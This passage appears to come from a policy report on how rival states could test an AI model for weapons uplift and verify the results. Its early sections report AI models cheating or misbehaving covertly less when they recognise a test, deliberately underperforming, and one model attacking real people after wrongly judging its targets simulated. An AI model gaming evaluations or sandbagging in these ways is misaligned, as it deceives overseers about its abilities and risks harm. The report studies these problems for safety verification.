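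Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported on tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised safety tests had risen from almost zero to near that of American models. An American or Chinese host would therefore face much the same problem.

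Some experiments have measured how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a more direct experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

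Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During a British hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in reruns the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Some models may recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour because of them.

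These experiments were mostly about alignment, measuring whether a model would cheat, deceive or attack when it had the chance. A weapons test measures what a model can do, and a model that behaves better when observed won't necessarily do worse at biology. To spoil a weapons test, it would have to recognise the test, deliberately underperform, and keep its weakness believable through weeks of varied questions and retraining. Recognising the test is the easiest of these, since a long series of questions about pathogens is suspicious in any setting. There is much less evidence that models would deliberately underperform without being told to. In the *Propensities Please* experiment, the researchers told the model that a high score would lead to retraining that would stop it from helping users, so it should secretly score lower.

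The alignment results are therefore a good reason to check for underperformance in weapons tests, but they don't show that it is happening. A model that recognizes a test might even answer more freely because it thinks its answers can't hurt anybody, which would help the testers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise warns that such recognition can make evaluators either underestimate or overestimate what they are measuring. The testers could present the same problem as an examination and as routine work, then compare the scores. They could also use harmless problems that need the same skills, since a model that plans difficult veterinary vaccine work well but fails at a closely related weapons task deserves a closer look. Apollo Research also says that if a developer can suppress a model's internal sense of being in a test, it should let outside evaluators do the same.

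A host that deliberately hides a model's abilities is the greater worry between rival states. It can do this even if the model has no goals of its own, and it knows in advance what the testers will look for.

### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Hardware attestation is meant to show which model file a distant server is running, which comparing hashes of the file can't do. In the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), protected hardware hashes the weights once, when the model starts up. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash together with a random number the checker has just supplied, so that the host can't replay an old reply. The checker compares the signed hash with the hash of the tested model. A second signature ties a particular answer to those weights, the user's question and the developer's standing instructions to the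 model.

A host state physically possesses the machines, which is a serious weakness for attestation. Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to Scher and Thiergart, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements. Chinese testers also might not trust a chip designed in the United States. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of checks built into chips. Attestation covers only the servers that take part, so a host could run the declared model on those and a different one elsewhere.

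A hash check can be both too strict and too narrow. If the developer compresses the weights to save money, the hash changes completely even though the model may behave almost as before. The hash also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the weights, all of which affect what a user can get. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a model's name or identifier often doesn't identify which configuration a security claim is about. The host should therefore declare the whole system and keep a tamper-resistant record of later changes, so that testers can distinguish a minor adjustment from a new model.

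Testers can also sample the public service repeatedly and compare its answers with those of the tested model. They can't rely on identical answers, because the same model often answers the same question differently. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead asks models repeatedly for a random number. Each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern varies between models, so a large set of one-word replies can help identify the model. Public services don't always run the original model. The paper cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights.

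But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that sampling tests of this kind establish only statistical similarity, not that the weights are identical. Further training on weapons chemistry might not change which numbers a model picks most often. The host could also recognise the test questions and send them to the declared model while giving other users a different one. The same paper describes a stricter check for testers who have a trusted copy of the model. If they run it with the same random seed as the host, the two outputs should match almost exactly, and the testers can detect heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens.

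Repeating the checks at unpredictable times makes a swap harder to hide. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) proposes periodically replaying the same programming tasks through a service and treating a lasting change in behaviour as a warning, but acknowledges that this doesn't certify the weights. A hostile test could reasonably combine a hash of the preserved copy, attestation on the public servers, and sampling by people whom the host can't distinguish from ordinary customers. The host could still defeat all three, but it would need a more elaborate fraud involving more people.

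### Why a result expires

A negative finding applies to one model, with particular tools, tested by the methods available at the time. If the developer updates the model, the finding no longer covers what the public is using. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly between the version evaluators receive and its release, so the finding can be out of date before the test is over.

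A model can become more useful for weapons work even if its weights never change. Somebody may connect it to better laboratory software or discover a training method that brings out abilities the testers missed. Reflection, for example, has worked with partners to support further training of Beam and software that lets it act as an agent. A search that had a 67% chance of finding uplift in November might seem inadequate a year later, when any competent user can do more with the model than the testers could.

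The two governments could agree that the finding expires on a set date, perhaps six months after the test, or sooner after events such as a major update or a large jump in scores from a new method. A later team could then apply new methods to the preserved copy. Expiry is a more serious problem for open-weight models. If a second test goes badly, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Testers of an open model should therefore allow a wide margin for methods that don't exist yet.

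Testers can't examine models that a state hasn't declared, so even a recent finding doesn't cover them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for undeclared activity as a separate task from checking what a state has declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice a much stronger secret model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, but think its use for AI development or hacking could be hard to detect. A model that helped a few dozen scientists in a closed weapons laboratory would probably be just as hard to find.

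## What a rival's report is worth

Outsiders will see only the rival's report, not the search, and must decide how much of it to believe. The testers' government would like the host's claim to be false. Research on biased advice offers some encouragement, because an adviser with a known bias can be more useful than a neutral one when he recommends something against that bias. But a rival state may have other interests, which may give it reasons to keep quiet if it discovers weapons uplift.

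### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

Political leaders often take advice mainly from people who share their leanings. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that this can be rational even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and the leader doesn't value agreement for its own sake. An adviser reduces a lot of evidence to a recommendation, and a biased one needs more evidence before he recommends the course he dislikes. When he does recommend it, the evidence for it is probably strong.

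An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a test of an AI model can produce clean, ambiguous or alarming evidence. The chances are 10%, 30% and 60% if the model gives uplift, and 50%, 40% and 10% if it doesn't. Three testers see the same evidence, but outsiders hear only their verdicts. The rival reports uplift unless the evidence is clean. A friend of the host reports it only if the evidence is alarming, and a neutral tester tosses a coin when the evidence is ambiguous. An outsider who starts with a 30% suspicion of uplift should end up here:

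| Tester | Chance of uplift after a negative report | Chance of uplift after a positive report |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 8% | 44% |
| Neutral | 13% | 52% |
| Friend | 16% | 72% |

If a suspicious government will accept the host's claim only when it puts the chance of uplift below 10%, only the rival can change its mind. A trusting government that will restrict the model only above 60% would act on the friend's accusation but not the rival's, which leaves its estimate at 44%. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Wing Suen, 2004) makes the general point that someone who strongly favours one option gets little use from an adviser who readily recommends the other. Calvert's result therefore favours a rival tester only when the audience already doubts the host, but that is the audience the host most needs to convince.

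Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. If a biased adviser unexpectedly opposes a proposal, as when a general who nearly always favours intervention advises against one, a leader learns before acting that it could do harm. Myers argues that a neutral adviser can't provide the same warning. The advice matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes. In an AI test the surprising advice is a reassurance instead of a warning, so wrongly believing it has different consequences. A leader who wrongly heeds the general gives up an operation, while a government that wrongly believes a rival's finding of no uplift may let a dangerous model spread.

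The rival in the example never lies about what it saw, but it reads ambiguous evidence harshly. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who also decide how hard to look and what to disclose. Advisers who disagree more with the decision maker have a stronger incentive to gather information, but they reveal less of what they find. The decision maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. These advisers share the decision maker's goals and differ only in their beliefs. A rival state has different goals as well, so it will probably disclose even less.

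### What the rival can do after the test

Once the testers have finished, their government can choose among four kinds of announcement:

- It can report truthfully. A true positive finding embarrasses the host, so the rival has an obvious motive to publish it. A true negative is a favour to a competitor. The rival might still publish one because it wants outsiders to believe its future accusations, or because it has asked the host to test its own model honestly in return.
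- It can invent a positive finding. This might delay the model's release, put off foreign customers, or justify weapons research at home, which is how Alibek says his superiors used the Soviet tour of American sites.
- It can conceal a real finding. The rival may want to use the model in its own weapons programme, or save the accusation for a more useful moment. Publishing might also show how much its own specialists know.
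- It can stay vague. The statement that testers "could not rule out" uplift is almost always true, so the host can't refute it, and the suspicion survives at little risk to the rival's reputation.

A rival state's temptation to conceal uplift depends on who would gain from it. A state with an advanced weapons programme has little use for a model that only raises novices to the level of a trained technician, and it has reason to fear that model, since terrorists could use it against the state's own cities. But it might well stay silent about a model that solved a problem its own specialists couldn't. A rival's finding of no uplift should therefore be more believable when it concerns help for terrorists than when it concerns help for governments.

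### How much each kind of dishonesty matters

As before, *d* is the probability that the testers find real uplift, and the outsider starts with a 30% suspicion. Let *f* now be the probability that the rival invents a finding after any empty search, including one that missed real uplift, and let *c* be the probability that it conceals a real finding. For now, assume that every report is either positive or negative. After a negative report, the probability of uplift is

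0.3[(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dc*] / (0.3[(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dc*] + 0.7(1 − *f*))

The first term in the square brackets covers uplift that the testers missed, and the second covers uplift that they found and hid. After a positive report, the probability is

0.3[*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*f*] / (0.3[*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*f*] + 0.7*f*)

Suppose the rival finds uplift 70% of the time, invents a finding in 10% of empty searches and conceals nothing. The first formula gives 0.081/(0.081 + 0.63), or about 0.11. The second gives 0.219/(0.219 + 0.07), or about 0.76. Other kinds of behaviour lead to very different results:

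| Tester | *d* | *f* | *c* | After a negative | After a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that conceals nothing | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Rival that conceals half its finds | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Rival that invents half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Rival that does both | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Honest friend of the host | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

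If a rival invents findings of uplift, its accusations become unreliable, but its reports of finding no uplift remain as informative as before, provided it conceals nothing. Inventing findings makes these negative reports rarer by the same proportion whether or not the model gives uplift, so the odds of uplift after a negative report are the same as if the rival had invented nothing.

Concealment does more damage to what the host wants from the test. A negative report from a rival is worth as much as one from an honest tester who finds uplift with probability

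*d*(1 − *c*/(1 − *f*))

When *d* is 0.7, *f* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, this comes to 0.31. The rival searches more than twice as well as the friend, but an outsider learns almost nothing more from the rival's negative report than from the friend's.

When *f* and *c* add up to 1, as they do for the rival that does both, the report is worthless. When they add up to more than 1, outsiders should treat the report as evidence against its own conclusion. If they think the rival invents findings half the time and conceals 80% of its real ones, an accusation should lower their estimate from 30% to about 20%, which strengthens the host's claim. Political scientists have seen something similar in voters, who sometimes think better of a candidate they like after hearing something bad about him. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013)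 describes conditions under which a rational voter would react that way.

Outsiders don't know *f* or *c* and have to guess. If they take *f* to be 0.1 and think the rival is equally likely to conceal none of its finds or half of them, a negative report should leave their estimate at about 17%. Rules for the test can improve on that by making dishonesty harder.

### Settling a disputed finding

If the rival reports uplift, the host will almost certainly deny it. The two sides could be disagreeing about any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

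| Point in dispute | Evidence that could settle it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the declared model wrote the answer | A third party reruns the recorded session on the preserved copy | Very little, if both sides signed the record |
| Whether the answer is correct | Independent specialists check it | Steps that nobody can safely or lawfully try |
| Whether the user needed AI to get it | A trial compares people with and without the model | Whether the volunteers resemble real attackers |
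| Whether the help is significant | Both sides apply a threshold they agreed in advance | Whether they chose the right threshold |

Whether a transcript is genuine should be the easiest dispute to settle, because a rerun with the original random seed would expose a forgery. But the rival could still present a genuine transcript as more dangerous than it is. Vaccari (2023) points out that in many situations information isn't fully verifiable and parties can misreport it at a reasonable cost. This applies to claims of weapons uplift, because a transcript can prove what the model wrote but not what a terrorist could do with it.

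Having a third party try to reproduce the finding would still help a lot. An accusation from the rival that invents a finding in half of its empty searches raises the estimate only to 42%. Suppose a third party can confirm 90% of real findings and wrongly confirms 5% of invented ones. The estimate then rises to 92% if the third party confirms the accusation, and drops to 16% if it tries and fails. The rival would also have less reason to invent findings, since most of them would not be confirmed.

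Fixing the tests beforehand makes it harder for the rival to mislead by reporting results selectively. Suppose testers compare volunteers with and without the model on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model gives no help, there is about a 64% chance that at least one measure will suggest it does. The rival could publish that measure and leave out the other 19 without inventing anything. The two sides could instead agree in advance on one main measure, the size of the difference that counts as significant, and who will do the grading.

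The testers could keep their questions secret from the host by publishing only a hash of the question list before they start. They could later show the list to a third party, which could check it against the hash to confirm that they hadn't changed it.

A fixed list has a drawback, because good testers follow up on surprises. If a model shows an unexpected ability in the third week, excluding everything off the list would discard the most valuable result of the test. The rules could allow such findings but require confirmation on a fresh set of tasks before they count. A host could also tune its model to score just below the threshold, and in a close case the rival will say it did.

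### Proof that is too dangerous to show

The most convincing evidence of uplift might be working instructions for a weapon, but publishing them would cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. A dishonest rival could therefore claim to have found uplift and say that its proof is too dangerous to show anybody. Outsiders should treat such a claim as unverified, however alarming it sounds.

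The rival could show the evidence only to the host. Calvert's reasoning would then apply to the host's response. If the host admits the problem, everybody should believe it, because the admission goes against its interest. A denial would mean little, since the host would deny the problem whether or not it was guilty. The host might also quietly withdraw the model, which would suggest a problem but could have a commercial explanation. People who find security flaws in software often do something similar, telling the company privately and publishing after it has had time to fix them. But a developer can't fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

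A small panel of specialists from other countries could examine the evidence under guard and publish only a verdict. Suitable specialists are scarce, because states with deep knowledge of biological or chemical weapons are often allied with one side, and states without it may be unable to judge the evidence. Sharing a working nuclear weapon design with a panel member could also violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make such weapons.

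The rival could also demonstrate the model's ability on a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as planning work on a virus that doesn't infect people. Anyone could watch the demonstration and repeat it. The host could reasonably reply that skill with a harmless virus doesn't prove skill with a dangerous one, particularly if the host had removed knowledge about dangerous pathogens from the training text. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if the panel also checked a few of the real answers and confirmed that the model performed about as well on them.

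### Concealed findings and silence

Others can expose an invented finding by trying to reproduce it, but they can't do that with a finding the rival never reports. Lawyers and economists often hope that competition between interested parties will bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied parties who can supply verifiable information and found that competition between them is not generally enough if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, though sufficiently opposed interests can help. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the paper's conditions: the truth will come out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known.

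An AI test seems to meet that condition as long as the rival would rather expose any uplift than use it. The host wants everyone to know if there is no uplift, and the rival wants everyone to know if there is. If the rival would rather use the uplift, neither party wants the truth known, and their hostility no longer protects anyone else.

A deadline can deal with vague reports, but not with concealment. The rival might have 30 days after the test to file a positive finding with evidence, after which silence, or a statement that the testers could not rule out uplift, would count as a negative. This removes the rival's easiest way to keep suspicion alive. The countdown should pause whenever the host withholds access it had promised, or the host could win by stalling. The rival also needs a way to file late with an explanation, because testers who discovered something on day 31 would otherwise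 have to keep it to themselves. Even with this rule, silence from a rival that conceals half of its finds would lower the estimate only to 23%.

As a more direct safeguard, the testers could deposit a sealed report with a third country before their own government reads it, so that officials couldn't later remove or add findings. *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model* (Rasmusen, 2008) explains why the rival itself might want this. A biased party that uses an intermediary to gather and pass on information does best when any attempt to convey its bias to that intermediary is certain to be exposed, while a mere chance of exposure may not help it at all. The rival would therefore gain credibility if it published its instructions to the testers and gave up private contact with them during the test. Outsiders would still have to worry about private instructions given beforehand and about pressure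 on testers who have to go home afterwards.

The two sides could also seal a complete record of the sessions. Because the testers' questions may be secret, the key could be split between two third countries, so that the record could be opened only if both agreed. Suppose the record holds 10,000 exchanges, 20 of which reveal the concealed uplift. An auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and one who reads 1,000 has a nearly 90% chance. The auditor also has to recognise the uplift, which may take the same rare expertise as the test. And if the model is open-weight, the rival can run its most revealing tests at home, where no one records them.

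### Using more than one rival

Inviting several rivals is an obvious answer to the risk that one will hide what it finds. Suppose each rival finds uplift 70% of the time when it exists, invents findings in 10% of empty searches and conceals half its real findings. A negative report from one rival then lowers the estimated probability of uplift to 23%. Negative reports from two lower it to 17%, and negative reports from three lower it to 12%, about the same as a negative report from one rival that conceals nothing.

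This calculation assumes that the rivals miss or conceal uplift independently, which is optimistic. Uplift that is hard for one team to find will usually be hard for the others to find, and allied governments may agree to keep the same secret.

The choice of rivals matters more than their number. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. A debate that allows rebuttal can then reveal the whole truth. These experts already know the truth, whereas rivals testing an AI model have to search for it, so a second rival with the same bias could still find something the first had missed.

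The host and the rival are already biased in opposite directions, so the rules should at least let the host answer the report and let the rival reply. If the fear is concealment, however, it would help to add a second tester, from a state that concealment would harm. A neighbour that fears both countries' weapons programmes would be a better choice than the rival's closest ally.

Adding testers can even make things worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when parties lose something by disclosing verifiable information, each discloses less if it expects others to disclose more, and the audience may end up worse informed. This could apply to an AI test if publishing a finding reveals a state's methods, because each team may hope that another will publish instead. If parties instead lose something by concealing or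 falsifying information, then under some conditions each discloses more when it expects others to do so. It would therefore be useful to have penalties for concealment, and an audited record to detect it, in place before a second or third rival joins.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that listening to a second adviser can make the first less truthful, in a model where advisers can say anything and offer no proof. Suppose a tester wants outsiders' estimate to be 10 points higher than the evidence warrants. If a lie would raise it by 35 points, the lie overshoots by 25, so the tester prefers the truth. But if outsiders also listen to a second tester, the same lie might raise the estimate by only 15 points, overshooting by 5, and the tester would prefer to lie. In the model, advisers stay truthful only if a lie would move the estimate by at least roughly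 twice their bias. A rival that always wants as much suspicion as possible would not meet this condition even as the only tester, so its unsupported word is worth very little, and the host should insist on evidence.

### Who is persuaded

The rival government knows better than any other audience whether its testers found anything and whether it has told the truth about the result. An empty search should therefore lower its own estimate from 30% to 11%, even if it publicly accuses the host. The test could calm the rival without convincing any other country, which would be useful if the rival was considering its own weapons programme in response. This effect depends on the testers reporting honestly to their superiors, who may not welcome a negative result.

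A negative finding would probably persuade the rival's allies more easily than other outsiders. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that governments believe unwelcome news mainly from sources on their own side. In 1982 the American mediator Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd credits Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes that another scholar doubts both the sympathy and the importance of the invasion threat. By the same reasoning, a government that depends on the rival for its security has good reason to believe the rival when it reports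 that the host's model gives no weapons uplift.

The host's allies mostly believe the host already, and they can easily dismiss an accusation from a habitual critic. They would learn more if one of their own found that the model provides weapons uplift. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, report a similar pattern in public support for American military action, where British and French vetoes give the public valuable information because people don't expect them.

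Uncommitted states are the hardest to convince, and they may matter most commercially, since both countries want to sell them AI. They can easily disagree about how biased the rival is. Suppose two of them each start with a 30% suspicion that the model gives weapons uplift, and both read the rival's report that it does. One thinks the rival would invent a finding in 10% of tests that found nothing, so it raises its estimate to 76%. The other thinks the rival would do so in half of them, and only goes up to 42%. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that such disagreements about a source's bias can keep people's opinions apart even when they see plenty of the same information. Some states may not look at the same information at all. In an experiment reported in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021), many people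 chose sources that leaned towards what they already believed, even though the task was deliberately abstract.

Kydd gives a reason for caution about the usual remedy, a neutral judge. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has an incentive to tell each side whatever will make it back down, true or not. An international body that wanted good relations between the host and the rival might similarly play down a real finding. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, defines neutrality more practically, counting an institution as neutral if its members have varied and representative preferences. For an AI test, this suggests a panel that includes friends of the host, friends of the rival and states close to neither. An uncommitted government with its own specialist on the panel could ask that specialist what he saw, and would have less need to guess how often the rival lies.

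## What testers could steal or leak, and how their access can be limited

A rival that tests a host's model may take home parts of the model or the weapons help it came to look for. The host may work out what the rival's weapons specialists know, and outsiders may steal records from either side. The host's losses from these leaks are the *s* in the earlier model of acceptance, so reducing them makes a clean host more willing to agree to the test. A large model's weights are much easier to protect than a useful idea about weapons, because a narrow connection keeps anyone from copying the weights out unnoticed, while a tester can remember the idea.

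### What each side could take

The weights are probably the most valuable thing testers could steal, because anyone who has them can run, copy and retrain the model indefinitely. Their size gives some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, while 10,000 answers of 1,500 words come to about 90 megabytes. If the host let only that much data leave the building each day, getting the weights out that way would take about 30 years. The realistic danger is that someone copies the file directly from the server.

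The 90 megabytes of text are also valuable as training data, since developers often train one model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Transcripts of a weapons test would be unusually dangerous training material because specialists would have written the questions and marked the best answers.

The rival could also learn how the developer trains its models. Testers have good reason to ask which subjects the developer removed from the training text, but the answer would reveal how it filters its data. Testers with white-box access may also be able to infer parts of the model's design. If any tester finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards, it may also work on the public version and on the developer's next model. The host can fix the weakness if testers report it promptly, but the rival's government may hear about it first.

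Help with weapons is the hardest thing to keep from the testers, because the purpose of the test is to look for it. If the model does give uplift, the rival gains some of that uplift by finding it.

Most of these losses apply only to closed models. The developer of an open-weight model such as Beam would risk little beyond its internal documents and any unreleased versions.

The host can also learn from the testers' questions. If a tester asks why a particular purification step fails, somebody in the rival's programme has probably tried it. The testers could hide 500 real questions among 9,500 decoys, which would take little besides computing time. But they would tend to follow up on the answers that interest them, which would reveal which questions were real unless they pursued the decoys just as carefully. The host's developer may also learn the testers' elicitation methods and use them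 to improve its products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This prompt raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions.

Third parties could steal the test transcripts from any organisation that stores them. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 1% if one organisation keeps them for six months, and 33% if four organisations keep them for five years.

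The same paper grades the risks of four kinds of technical cooperation between rivals:

| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
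| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The paper calls these grades preliminary, and the ones for evaluations are probably too low for a weapons test by a rival state, because they also cover harmless work such as testing for bias. The paper suggests that rivals avoid exposing secrets by sticking to less sensitive subjects, which isn't possible in a weapons test. It also says that a rival with access to a model is unlikely to do harm completely undetected. That seems right for sabotage or copying files, but a tester could remember an answer without anyone being able to detect it.

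### Four limits and where they fail

The simplest precaution is to run the model on isolated machines in a building the host controls. With no outside connection and no way to plug in a device, the testers would struggle to steal the weights. However, the host could record every question, and the testers would have to trust that its machines ran the declared model. The testers could bring their own equipment, but after the hidden antennas in Iraq, a host would probably insist on inspecting it. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, is a workable precedent. Observers may use only certified sensors of a set resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. An AI host could likewise inspect the testers' computers on arrival and keep them afterwards.

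Secure hardware could protect both the host's weights and the testers' questions. The host would load encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment, the testers would send encrypted questions, and the chip would decrypt both only inside its protected area. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, early trials suggest that such arrangements can keep an evaluator's test data private. But a host that holds the machines can attack them physically, as with attestation, so a failure would be more likely to expose the questions than the weights. Moving the machines to a neutral country would remove this imbalance but give that country a chance to steal from both sides. Secure hardware also can't hide the model's answers from the testers, who have to read them.

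The host could also ban phones and private notes and allow out only a report that both sides have checked. This works well against bulk theft, but a tester could still hide a secret in a short report. If the tester can choose between two equally good words in 500 places, those choices can encode 500 bits, or about 60 characters. A fixed form with boxes for numbers would leave much less room for hidden messages. A tester might also be able to memorise 60 characters and carry them out without a code.

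Finally, both sides could promise to keep no data, but neither could prove that it had kept no copy. Witnesses to the shredding of a hard drive can confirm only that this drive is gone. Deleting everything immediately would also destroy the sealed session record, which an auditor might need. A better plan is for the two outside countries that share the record's key to destroy the key on an agreed date. Every copy of the encrypted record, including stolen ones, would then be unreadable unless somebody had also copied the key.

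### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability", which goes beyond a promise that inspectors will ignore what they were not sent to see. The evidence of compliance must be separable from other secrets, and the inspected party must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He would test how much leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. He would also limit how long inspectors keep their records, since future AI systems may extract more from them than today's can.

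Daley is referring to the monitoring of computing power. A government can report how much computation a training run used without revealing what the model was for. In a weapons test, the evidence is often itself the secret, because an answer that proves the model provides uplift also gives that uplift to the tester who reads it.

Part of a test could still meet the requirement if the rival loaded its questions and an answer key into a sealed machine, where a program both sides had inspected would grade the model and release only a score. This would keep the model's answers from the rival's staff and the questions from the host.

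A rival that sees only test scores can still extract information from the model if it receives enough of them. For example, it might want a number that the model can supply, such as the best temperature for a reaction. It could write a question whose answer key accepts only values above a certain point, see whether the model passes, and halve the remaining range with each new question. Twenty pass-or-fail results can distinguish more than a million possible values. Releasing only one total for the whole list of questions limits this leak. For 200 pass-or-fail questions, a total score reveals less than eight bits of information, while separate marks could reveal up to 200.

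Sealed grading is weakest at handling unexpected answers, which should be a hostile test's main strength. A fixed list of questions doesn't let specialists pursue a surprising answer, and a grading program may miss a good idea that isn't in its answer key. Letting the host filter what the testers take away also conflicts with the testers' privacy, because the host can't check everything they collected without reading their questions. A neutral technician could do the checking instead, but both sides would have to trust the technician.

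Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable. He cites research that reduced disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

### The Glass Perimeter

Secure chips protect both sides only if both trust the chips. That trust is hard to establish, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that standard optical inspection would not find. A draft design by Naci Cankaya, nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter", tries to avoid shared electronics. Each side uses only its own computers, which communicate by light. When both sides need the same data, an optical splitter copies the signal. The splitter contains no electronics, so it can't alter what passes through it.

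Cankaya designed the system to check what a rival's data centre does from day to day:

1. Every answer that leaves the building passes through a splitter, and one copy goes to a computer on the site that belongs to the rival.
2. That computer calculates a hash of the answer and signs it. The host calculates the same hash, checks that the message contains nothing else, and forwards it to the rival's capital.
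3. The rival picks some of the hashes for audit, by any method it likes.
4. In a sealed room at the data centre, the host gives another of the rival's computers the original question, the weights and anything else it needs to repeat the calculation.
5. That computer checks that the rerun produces the same hash and that the content was allowed. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The rival's computer briefly holds the whole model, so the design depends heavily on that narrow exit. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. At 10,000 audits a day, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about two million years. A 200-character formula could leave in four hours, but the computer would have to report many false violations to spell it out, which the host would notice. (Some signature schemes also let a signer hide extra bits in the signature itself. The two sides would need one that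 allows only a single valid signature for each message.)

For a no-uplift claim, the Glass Perimeter would be most useful after the search, to check that the public service runs the declared model and does not help users with weapons. Unlike hardware attestation, it could do this without both sides having to trust a chip. It is less suited to the search itself, because specialists need to read the model's answers and change their approach, and they will remember what they read after they leave.

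One adaptation would replace the people in the room with software. The rival could install its own AI tester on its own computer and connect it to the host's model through an optical link. The AI tester could question the model for weeks, follow up on surprises and release only a completed form. Both sides would then destroy the storage, leaving no memory of the test to take home. But the rival would have to load the tester with weapons knowledge and leave that knowledge on the host's territory for weeks. It would also need to trust the AI tester's judgement, since no human specialist would have seen the answers. The Glass Perimeter is at an early stage, and nobody appears to have used it for an adversarial test of this kind.

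### American export and secrecy rules

An American host would need its own government's permission, and the rules can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards and expose the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

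Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. Commerce had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought those powers did not already cover it. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

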